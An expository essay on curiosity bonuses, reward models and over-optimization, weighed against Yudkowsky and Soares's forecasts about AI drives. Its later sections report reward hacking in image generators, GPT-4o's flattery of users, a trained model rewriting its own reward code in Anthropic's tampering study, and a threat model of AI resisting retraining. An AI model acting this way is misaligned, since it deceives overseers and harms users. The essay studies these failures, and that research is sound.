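A predictor that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would score 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw error had learned essentially nothing about the fixed patterns. Rewarding one-step improvement fixed most of this failure but still did worse than wandering at random. The best practical method trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain at each square however long the agent studied it, and subtracted that estimate from the current error. For the coin, the resulting reward is 1 − 1 = 0. The random walk did well partly because the grid had no obstacles, and nobody yet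 knows how the best practical method performs in a complicated environment.

Other repairs have different weaknesses. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an agent rewarded for novelty would ignore a television that switches among a few pictures, but could be trapped forever by an endless supply of new ones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes exploration that withstands noise as an open problem. Its learning-progress method did best of seven in a noisy driving simulation, where the agent covered 67 percent of the possible states. Without noise it covered 76.5 percent, while four rival methods covered between 82 and 91 percent, so resistance to noise can evidently come with slower exploration where there is none. One of those rivals fell from 91 percent to 13 when the researchers added noise.

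Even a perfect measure of learning would not measure the value of what the agent learns. The fixed patterns in Bhaskara and Wang's grid were meaningless, yet their best practical agent spent 71 percent of its last 5,000 steps among them. This was acceptable to the experimenters, who only wanted an accurate predictor. But an agent with the same bonus and an unlimited supply of telephone directories could keep memorizing numbers indefinitely.

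The original bonus was flawed by its designers' standard because it rewarded agents for surprises that taught them nothing. Researchers noticed early and have kept improving the formula since. They could do this because they had written the reward themselves, had a separate measure of success, such as reaching the end of the maze, and could retrain an agent that had no way to resist. The agent that watched static was doing exactly what training rewarded, so the fault was in the choice of reward, as it was with engagement ranking. The episode is encouraging about faulty rewards that designers can inspect, but less so about drives that emerge in training without anyone specifying them.

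### Curiosity in language models

Chatbot developers usually try to instil curiosity by describing a character and training the model to match it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes curiosity among the traits the company wants Claude to have. In a 2024 post about Claude's character, the company said it had the model write replies to invented messages and rank them by how well they fitted the desired traits, then used the rankings in training. This rewards a model for sounding curious. It might also produce a drive to seek out information, but the model's tone alone can't show whether it did.

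Conversations between two copies of a model can show what it does without a task. For the system card of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic connected two copies and gave them minimal instructions, for example that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They sounded curious and enthusiastic, then profusely grateful. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emojis or blank messages representing silence.

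Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript and "eternal" 54 times. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, including some that gave the model a harmful task.

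Only some later models show the pattern. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stage within the first half and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not reach it. The researchers did not run these conversations with the study's strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Section 5*, an unofficial summary of the welfare assessment for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, spiritual behaviour was less common in that model than in its predecessors.

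Models' drift into a habitual style seems to be more general than their drift into spiritual content. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics. The debates started out similar, then moved toward a style typical of the model, whatever the topic. One explanation the paper cites for the Opus 4 conversations is that each copy returns the other's warmth slightly intensified. If each turn strengthened a tendency by 10 percent, it would grow about seventeenfold in 30 turns. On this account, a small bias shared by both copies is enough to produce the repetition, even without a drive toward bliss.

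Another of Anthropic's results counts against such a drive. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they typically ended it after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. Yet when Anthropic later showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model expressed wonder and curiosity and concluded that such conversations should continue. A model's praise for a state is therefore poor evidence that it would act to reach that state.

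Human volunteers showed that their curiosity was a real motive by giving up money, or accepting pain, for answers they couldn't use. A comparable test for a language model would check whether it gives up something else it pursues to find something out. Anthropic ran a simpler test, in which Opus 4 repeatedly chose between two tasks. The model strongly avoided harmful tasks, preferred open-ended ones to prescriptive ones, and slightly preferred easy ones. It showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task. The test wasn't designed to measure curiosity, and the preference for open-ended tasks is compatible with curiosity. But the results give little sign that the model is curious enough to choose harder work.

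### Investigating without curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to investigate the world thoroughly without enjoying it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that an agent with no interest in new information would fail, but say that delight in discovery is only one way to motivate investigation. An agent could instead estimate the value of information and investigate whenever the expected benefit justifies the effort.

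The obvious objection is that many discoveries come from following up an oddity for no particular reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can learn from experience how often doing so leads to something valuable. Suppose it has records of 1,000 discoloured patches of ground, three of which hid $10,000 each. Digging up a patch yields $30 on average, so it is worth spending $20 to dig up another, even if nothing about that patch suggests treasure. The agent would dig because of its records and find the same money as a person who dug out of curiosity.

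An agent that already investigates in this way has no obvious reason to add a taste for discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding one to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get somewhere, and someone who enjoyed the act itself might stay in the driveway, opening and closing the door. Pointing out that curiosity feels good would not persuade the agent either. In their example, an AI that wants only titanium cubes can correctly predict that it would be glad to have become a happier kind of mind, and still refuse the change because it would result in fewer cubes.

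Soares made part of this case in an earlier post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. It distinguishes curiosity as something people value for its own sake, curiosity as an evolved drive, and the investigative behaviour the drive produces. He argues that an AI will probably need the behaviour, but that this doesn't imply it will have the drive or value discovery for its own sake.

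One commenter replied that a superintelligence might be able to plan all its investigations, but a system in training can't yet do so, and a curiosity drive is an effective way to bring it to that point. The maze experiment supports this, since the agent without a bonus never found the exit. Another commenter pointed out that artificial systems can share experience among copies and learn from enormous amounts of human data, so they may need less curiosity than an animal that has to learn everything in one lifetime. Both points seem right, which makes it hard to predict whether a given training method will produce the drive.

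Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that starts out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This part of their argument is weaker because the titanium example counts against it. An AI that values discovery for its own sake could predict that after the replacement it would make only useful discoveries, and refuse for the same reason the cube-maker refuses happiness. A person offered a drug that replaced curiosity with good judgement about useful facts might well refuse too. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure toward efficiency to AIs that don't otherwise prefer the emotional way. The replacement is therefore likely only if the AI valued curiosity as a means to something else.

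### One galaxy of cheesecakes

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to boredom. Their example is an AI that loves cheesecake. It uses up one galaxy testing recipes, then turns the rest of a billion galaxies into cheesecakes made from the best one. The earlier model of a diner choosing dishes shows why the AI would stop exploring.

Assume again that a recipe's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and let *M* be the number of cheesecakes that one galaxy can supply. After *M* trials, the best recipe falls short of perfection by about 1/*M*. Testing a second galaxy's worth would halve this shortfall, for a gain of 1/(2*M*) on each remaining cheesecake. With about a billion galaxies left, the total gain is

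10⁹ × *M* × 1/(2*M*) = 500 million

measured in perfect cheesecakes. But recipes tried at random have an average quality of only 0.5, so the tests would cost about *M*/2. A large galaxy contains more than 10⁴⁰ kilograms of ordinary matter. If each cheesecake weighs a kilogram, the cost exceeds the gain by a factor of more than 10³⁰. On these assumptions, even the first galaxy is far more than the AI needs.

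Now suppose that the AI also values novelty, gaining an extra *v* whenever it eats a recipe it has never tried. A random new recipe is then worth 0.5 + *v* on average, compared with almost 1 for the best one, so with any *v* below 0.5 the AI still repeats the best recipe endlessly. But after testing a vast number of recipes, it should be good at guessing which untried ones will be nearly as good as the best. If it can pick new recipes that average 0.99, a *v* of just over 0.01 will keep it trying new ones for as long as good ones remain.

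The bleak ending therefore requires an AI that has almost no preference for novelty, or one that counts a trivial change, such as moving a single crumb, as a new recipe. The example shows that a capable mind could repeat itself forever without making a mistake, but it doesn't show how likely training is to leave out even a small preference for variety.

### Whether a different curiosity would be worthless

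Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to value some investigative strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They also accept that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They are more confident that such instincts would not closely match human curiosity. This is plausible, but a drive can differ from human curiosity and still lead to things that people value.

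The bonuses for prediction error and for improvement are far simpler than human curiosity. The error bonus keeps an agent watching coin tosses, while the improvement bonus, if measured well, gives it an accurate model of whatever it can learn. A powerful agent with an improvement bonus might work out new physics, because a general law improves many predictions at once, and people would value that knowledge if they could share in it. It might also spend ages on telephone directories. The value of its discoveries to humans would depend on whether its drive favoured general laws over lists of facts, and we could not determine that from a general measure of the drive's similarity to human curiosity.

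*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, considers whether an AI that did value interesting things would protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could almost certainly find more interesting uses for the matter and energy that humans need. Even if it found humans the most interesting thing possible, they expect the result to be horrible. For example, the AI might keep preserved brains or occasionally run digital copies of people under controlled conditions.

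This argument applies even to an AI with exactly human curiosity. Human collectors have killed and pinned millions of butterflies out of ordinary interest in them, and such an AI could treat people the same way unless it also cared what happened to them.

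## Learned taste in image generators and chatbots

A programmer can write a curiosity bonus as a formula, but nobody knows a formula for the beauty of a picture or the helpfulness of an answer. Developers therefore ask people to rate a system's outputs and train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict the ratings. They then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training gives an image generator a recognizable style and a chatbot a recognizable manner, and both look much like taste.

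The process can fail in two ways. The reward model may mispredict ratings, giving high scores to pictures that people would dislike, or it may accurately predict the high ratings people give to things that are bad for them. Image generators mostly fail in the first way, while flattering chatbots fail in the second.

### From ratings to a trained generator

Raters usually see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe how developers fit the reward model to these choices. They typically use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a predicted chance of winning:

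chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, it has an 88 percent chance.

Developers then adjust the generator to raise its average score. They also want it to stay near its starting behaviour, because the reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar outputs. The usual objective is to maximize

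average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the new model's outputs, where p(x) is the probability of output x under the new model and p₀(x) is its probability under the original. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when the new model often produces things that the original rarely did. β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

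At the best possible balance, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so r(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) must be the same for every output, where r(x) is its reward. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

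Suppose a generator produces a certain garish image once in a thousand tries, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 8 while giving every other image 6. People would give the garish image only 3.

| β | Share of garish images | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 6.01 | 5.98 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 6.10 | 5.84 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 6.88 | 4.68 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 7.91 | 3.13 |

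Most of the change happens as the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so a developer who relaxes it gradually may see little wrong until late. The predicted score rises throughout, while the true score falls by almost half. The reward model misjudges one in a thousand of the original generator's images. That error hardly matters before optimization, and someone who checked the reward model on a small sample of ordinary outputs would probably miss it, but after optimization nearly all the outputs are images it misjudges.

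*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under the penalty, every output the original model could produce keeps some probability, so the optimum never collapses to a single output. But that probability can be tiny. With β at 0.1, all the ordinary images together would appear about twice in a million tries. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a model toward a few outputs, and that the penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning.

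### Over-optimization

*Over-optimization* means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

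The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. The simplest method they tried was to generate *n* responses and keep the one with the highest score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

score = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using data up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

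Bigger reward models and more data both improved results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given distance from the original. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Ordinary measurement noise would not produce such a decline. If the small model's score were the true score plus well-behaved random error, the true score would rise more slowly than predicted but never fall. The decline therefore suggests that strong optimization finds outputs on which the reward model is badly or systematically wrong. These outputs are the closest parallel in machine learning to the gull chick's rod, which was also outside the range of stimuli that had shaped the chick's response.

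Training directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, does not avoid over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix over-optimization and may have made it worse.

In Gao's experiment, no person judged the optimized responses. The curves show how one network's scores diverge from another's, and the large model presumably had blind spots of its own. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for the effect of dataset size, so developers can't simply look up how many ratings they need.

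### Prettier pictures and extra limbs

Developers met the same problem when they began training image generators to make beautiful pictures. Many used an aesthetic score, which a small network computes from the output of an image-recognition system. In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise this score and several others. When they rewarded a generator for drawing the requested number of animals, as judged by another model, it learned to write rough versions of the number on its pictures, such as a misspelled "six" above eight turtles. The same year, Kevin Clark and colleagues reported that generators could produce less varied images and develop visual patterns specific to the reward used in training.

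This still happens with newer reward models. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) optimized the aesthetic score for pictures of animals, and two other measures of quality fell steadily as that score rose. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes generators that, late in training, added unrequested people to pictures or drifted toward an animation style.

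In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards. Training on HPS, a reward model built to predict which images people prefer, produced vivid, over-saturated pictures. Rewards for including the requested objects produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward also left structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

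The reward models were poor at detecting these faults. Given 202 pairs of images, one faulty and one not, HPS scored the faultless image higher 53 percent of the time. The aesthetic score did so 42 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the best existing reward model reached 68 percent. Hong's group then used about 200 example images to refine the instructions for a vision model that detects such faults. The resulting reward, ArtifactReward, reached 80 percent, and the group added it to training.

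The next table shows ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, of two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Generator and training | Realism | Beauty | Fit to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before training | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Small, HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Small, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Large, before training | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Large, HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Large, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

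As the theory predicts, the large generator's pictures became prettier and less realistic. But the small one improved on every measure, even with the flawed reward, probably because it had so much room to improve. A bad proxy can still be useful for a while, but the better the system already is, the sooner the proxy's errors begin to matter.

The extra reward helped both generators considerably but made their pictures somewhat less beautiful. It works because somebody noticed the extra limbs and collected examples, so it does nothing for faults that nobody has noticed. Combining HPS with a reward for the right objects helped only partly, since both fail to detect the same structural faults. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), stopping early prevents the collapse but doesn't remove its cause, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports only that KL-type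 penalties delay it. The Gaussianity paper got better results by constraining the random noise from which the generator starts each picture. In its tests, the aesthetic score and the two independent measures rose together.

### What a reward model scores highest

Researchers can also skip the generator and search directly for whatever a reward model scores highest. Christian and colleagues did this with ten openly available reward models that performed well on a standard benchmark. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), which came to about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model.

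For a prompt asking for the best thing ever in one word, one reward model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and another, from the same developer, to "freedom". Longer answers were stranger. The model that gave "LOVE" 4.6 points gave 9.4 to "LIFE." with two asterisks in front. When the researchers dropped the one-word limit, their search found a string that scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" They call such strings linguistic "superstimuli", and the name fits because each piles up cues of warmth and emphasis without being a sensible answer.

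The reward models' rankings agreed only moderately with one another, and less with people's. More than 12,000 visitors to a website compared pairs of Wikipedia topics, and "Universe" ranked first. Its average rank among the reward models was about 320th. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another. Several models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appeared disproportionately in the responses that raters had rejected as unsafe. If so, the models had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse, another case of a cue standing in for a target.

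Reward models with similar benchmark results can therefore give their highest scores to completely different outputs, much as the peaked and linear responses to a cue agreed on the training cases and diverged beyond them. A developer could not use a benchmark of ordinary answers to predict how the models' top choices would differ.

A chatbot trained on one of these reward models would still be unlikely to talk this way. Suppose a nonsense string has an original probability of 10⁻²⁰ and scores 5 points above every ordinary answer. With β at 0.2, the formula multiplies its probability by e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, which still leaves it below one in a billion. With β at 0.1, the factor is e⁵⁰, and the string becomes about fifty times as likely as all the ordinary answers together. The protection therefore disappears abruptly as β falls. Real training has a further safeguard, because it can reinforce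 only what the generator produces, and the generator would probably never produce that string.

### Many models, one metaphor

Training on ratings may also make outputs more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 language models, repeating each request 50 times. They scored the similarity of the responses on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

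Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two or three times as often, so the effect remains but is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Nobody had measured how similar 50 people's answers would be. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and just changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. Even so, 80.5 percent of 750 answers from newer models compared time to a river.

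Neither group isolated the effect of reward models. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and mention shared training data as one possibility. The formula shows how ratings could contribute. If 40 percent of a model's metaphors are rivers, the reward model scores rivers half a point above the rest, and β is 0.2, the share rises to 89 percent. Reward models may well have such a bias, since Christian's group found that most of those they tested scored common words above rare ones.

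Raters who compare two answers at a time also can't detect repetition across many answers. A rater who sees one river metaphor may reasonably like it, and the reward model gives the millionth river metaphor the same score as the first. In the human cases, boredom pushed artists to try something new. Here each user might be satisfied, and only someone who looks at many answers together would notice the loss.

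### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 27 April OpenAI added instructions to reduce this, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

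OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The effect resembles changing the weights in a social media feed.

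OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well on automated tests, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results and user feedback were good. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns like the testers' block a release.

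People do like agreeable answers, so users' approval was not a measurement error. In a 2025 study of 11 leading models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. Participants still rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. A reward model trained on such ratings would reward flattery even if it predicted the ratings perfectly.

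Developers can reduce sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. This result comes from the company's own test, which covers only the kinds of flattery OpenAI thought to include.

### A drive for approval or a faulty signal

Yudkowsky and Soares see flattery as a drive that training has left in the model. They argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that a system built to help people would praise them only when praise was useful, whereas current models flatter even users at risk of psychosis. They conclude that AIs are learning to prioritize whatever earns a thumbs-up over what is good for the user, and that theory had long predicted this.

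On the rival reading, the April update's flattery resulted from an easily corrected error in the training signal. OpenAI gave too much weight to one reward, which changed the model's behavior, and users noticed within days. An added instruction removed much of the harm before engineers changed the model itself, which would be surprising if flattery were the model's overriding goal.

The episode fits both readings. OpenAI corrected it by going back to an older model, so the rollback doesn't show that training can remove a drive. The GPT-5 figures are better evidence for the rival reading, because they come from a new model with new training. But a model that wanted approval would also flatter less if its trainers began to disapprove of flattery. To tell the two readings apart, researchers need situations where a model could get a high score in a way that training never rewarded.

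Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built such a situation in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse behaviour, starting with flattery about politics, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a version without this training never did so in 100,000. Training the model not to flatter made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. A habit of pleasing the rater can therefore spread to other ways of getting a high score, although here it did so rarely and only after training designed to encourage it.

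The readings also differ less on GPT-4o than on later systems. Retraining works as long as people can see the fault and control the model, as they could in April 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with an AI for which those conditions no longer hold.

### Where the taste is

Usually one network judges the images and another produces them, so none of this shows that an image generator appreciates its pictures. Like the gull chick, the reward model responds to cues, but it does nothing to obtain them. The generator is more like the cuckoo chick, shaped to trigger a response in something else. After training, developers can delete the reward model, and the generator will still make over-saturated pictures.

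Over-optimization shows what a capable agent might find if it had a drive resembling a reward model. It does not show that training gives the generator such a drive. A high response can also mean less than it seems to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) searched for an image that would excite the simulated face area in a model that predicts human brain activity. The resulting image excited that area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face, but the paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

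The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, which tests language models' own preferences, offers a closer counterpart to the gull and its rod. Its researchers searched for inputs, called euphorics, that raise a model's "functional wellbeing", a measure based on what the model reports and chooses. According to Fortune (2026), some euphorics are short texts about warm sunlight, children's laughter and the smell of fresh bread, and others are optimized images. The images made a model report greater wellbeing, write more positively and become less likely to end a conversation. The researchers say that current systems are not necessarily conscious. Because the researchers found the inputs themselves, as Tinbergen did for the gulls, the results don't show whether a model would look for such inputs on its own.

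## Whether AI training would repeat the pattern

Of the machines described so far, only a maze agent with a television pursued a substitute that people find worthless. The forecast that more capable systems will do so still rests largely on the comparison with natural selection, which several people who share some of Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm about AI think is a poor one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest critique in a 2025 essay that also reviews their book. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published it. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, have raised other objections.

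### Concepts before drives

No early human had a concept of genetic fitness, so no mutation could attach a desire to it. By contrast, developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which it can hardly do well without representing what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. They train it to behave in particular ways only afterward. Both Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, and Carlsmith draw this contrast.

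The contrast weakens the first premise of the argument about AI, that a drive toward a cue is easier to produce than a drive toward the target. If a model already represents honesty, tying its behaviour to that concept may take no more adjustment than tying it to a surface feature of honest answers.

Carlsmith offers two kinds of evidence that this happens. Researchers who examine models' internals often find representations people can recognize, though he admits that researchers are more likely to notice those than unfamiliar ones. Fairly basic training on ratings has also produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to requests unlike those in training.

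The usual reply is that an AI could understand exactly what its developers meant by honesty and still have no motive to be honest, just as couples who understand natural selection still use condoms. The human case supports this reply only in part, because people learned about fitness long after selection had shaped their drives. Contraception shows that learning about fitness late doesn't rewrite a drive, but it can't show what happens when the knowledge comes first. Carlsmith accepts that knowledge doesn't guarantee human-like motives, and claims only that learning the concepts early makes such motives more likely.

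A better reply is that the model has already learned many other concepts too, including the concept of an answer people will like. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 970 pairs, the honest answer is also the pleasing one. In the other 30, the raters pick the pleasing answer over the honest one 20 times. A model that always gives the honest answer matches the raters 980 times, and one that always gives the pleasing answer matches them 990 times, so training slightly favours the wrong concept. The outcome depends on how raters judge the few cases where the honest and pleasing answers differ.

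Researchers can find out whether an existing model pursues honesty or approval by building situations in which the honest answer differs from the one that would win approval, then checking which the model gives. Carlsmith complains that pessimists read evidence from models' behaviour selectively. They cite Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that behaved bizarrely toward users in 2023, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easy. When he wrote, misbehaving models had mostly pursued goals that people could recognize, such as finishing a task, staying helpful or avoiding shutdown. He knew of no model that had reasoned its way to scheming because the world it most wanted would be worthless to humans.

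He added that this could change fast. He also found some of the reasoning transcripts published by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research creepy, and thinks it's plausible that models' motives would look quite alien to anyone who really understood them.

### Which part of human history resembles training

Yudkowsky treats the human love of ice cream as a case of training gone wrong. In *My objections* and in later exchanges with readers, Pope replied that by the ordinary standards of machine learning nothing went wrong at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

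1. A learner can acquire a behaviour because training rewarded that very behaviour, or by some other route.
2. Someone eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again. Training rewarded the behaviour directly.
3. Anyone who had watched which actions brought reward could have predicted this.
4. The AI failures most worth studying are those in which a system behaves well in training and badly afterwards. The ice cream eater behaves the same way throughout.
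5. The example therefore teaches only that developers shouldn't reward an AI for doing bad things.

These steps rest on Pope's view that evolution supplied the reward circuits and a brain that learns, and that each person then learned from their own experience. Nobody corrected mistaken rewards or collected better examples. On this view, a prehistoric hunter and a modern shopper are two learners with the same design but different experience. Neither is a trained system that has met new inputs, which is the case AI researchers want to understand.

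One of his critics matched up the parts differently.

| In human history | Pope's counterpart in AI | His critic's counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Designing the reward and the learning method | The long training run |
| One person's lifetime | The training run | A conversation or task after training |
| Eating ice cream | Doing what training rewarded | Reacting to something training never included |

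The critic also thought that most of Pope's complaints about evolution apply to AI training. Like evolution, gradient descent makes tiny adjustments over a huge number of steps. Developers want good answers, but they train models to predict text because text is plentiful.

Step 2 of Pope's argument holds for several of the cases in earlier sections. Mice learned to prefer glucose because glucose rewarded them, heavy users of social media had partly formed a habit, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for flattery before it flattered. But an incubator-hatched gull chick pecks at a striped rod without any reward in its lifetime having taught it to. Enquist and Arak selected their simulated networks on one set of images and tested them on another, which is the situation Pope says the ice cream case lacks. A woman who starts taking the pill works out in advance what it will do, rather than learning from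 earlier rewards for taking it.

Pope is therefore right about ice cream, but much of the other evidence holds despite his argument. The exceptions matter more for AI than ice cream does, because a very capable system would presumably choose many of its actions by working out their consequences, as the woman does.

Step 5 is sound advice, but developers find it hard to follow. Pope concedes that they often use reward models whose exact preferences they don't know. Another reader pointed out that when an agent keeps learning from new experience outside any curated data, its developers are in the position of natural selection, because they choose the mechanism that assigns rewards but not the rewards themselves. A third suggested collecting a system's surprises and retraining it in batches, without ever letting it learn in the field. That would restore some control but make learning slower.

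The choice between the table's columns is partly a choice of description, so no experiment can settle it. But researchers can measure how often training produces behaviour that it never rewarded. In Denison's study of reward tampering, which was one such test, the behaviour was rare.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also argues that evolution gives no support to the forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of their training, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had built in. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases. This objection seems right, because knowing how something happened lets people check, feature by feature,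 whether AI training has the same causes, and a blanket ban on the comparison would prevent that check.

### What developers can correct

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas natural selection would need generations to undo the effect of contraception on birth rates. Unlike natural selection, developers can also deliberately inspect a model, alter its training data, change the reward and start again.

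Developers can also look for a fault before it does any harm. Carlsmith points out that a tester with access to our ancestors could easily have shown that they didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake, just by asking them about a few odd choices, such as sex without children or children who don't carry their genes. Natural selection involves no such testing. He wants developers to hold some tests back from training, since a model trained until it passes a test may have learned only how to pass it.

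Yudkowsky and Soares think this advantage disappears when it is most needed. A system that knows its developers will retrain it may behave well until they no longer can, or it may resist. A much more capable system will also have options that its testers could not have offered it. They expect a superintelligence to constantly meet situations radically unlike its training, which current AIs meet only occasionally.

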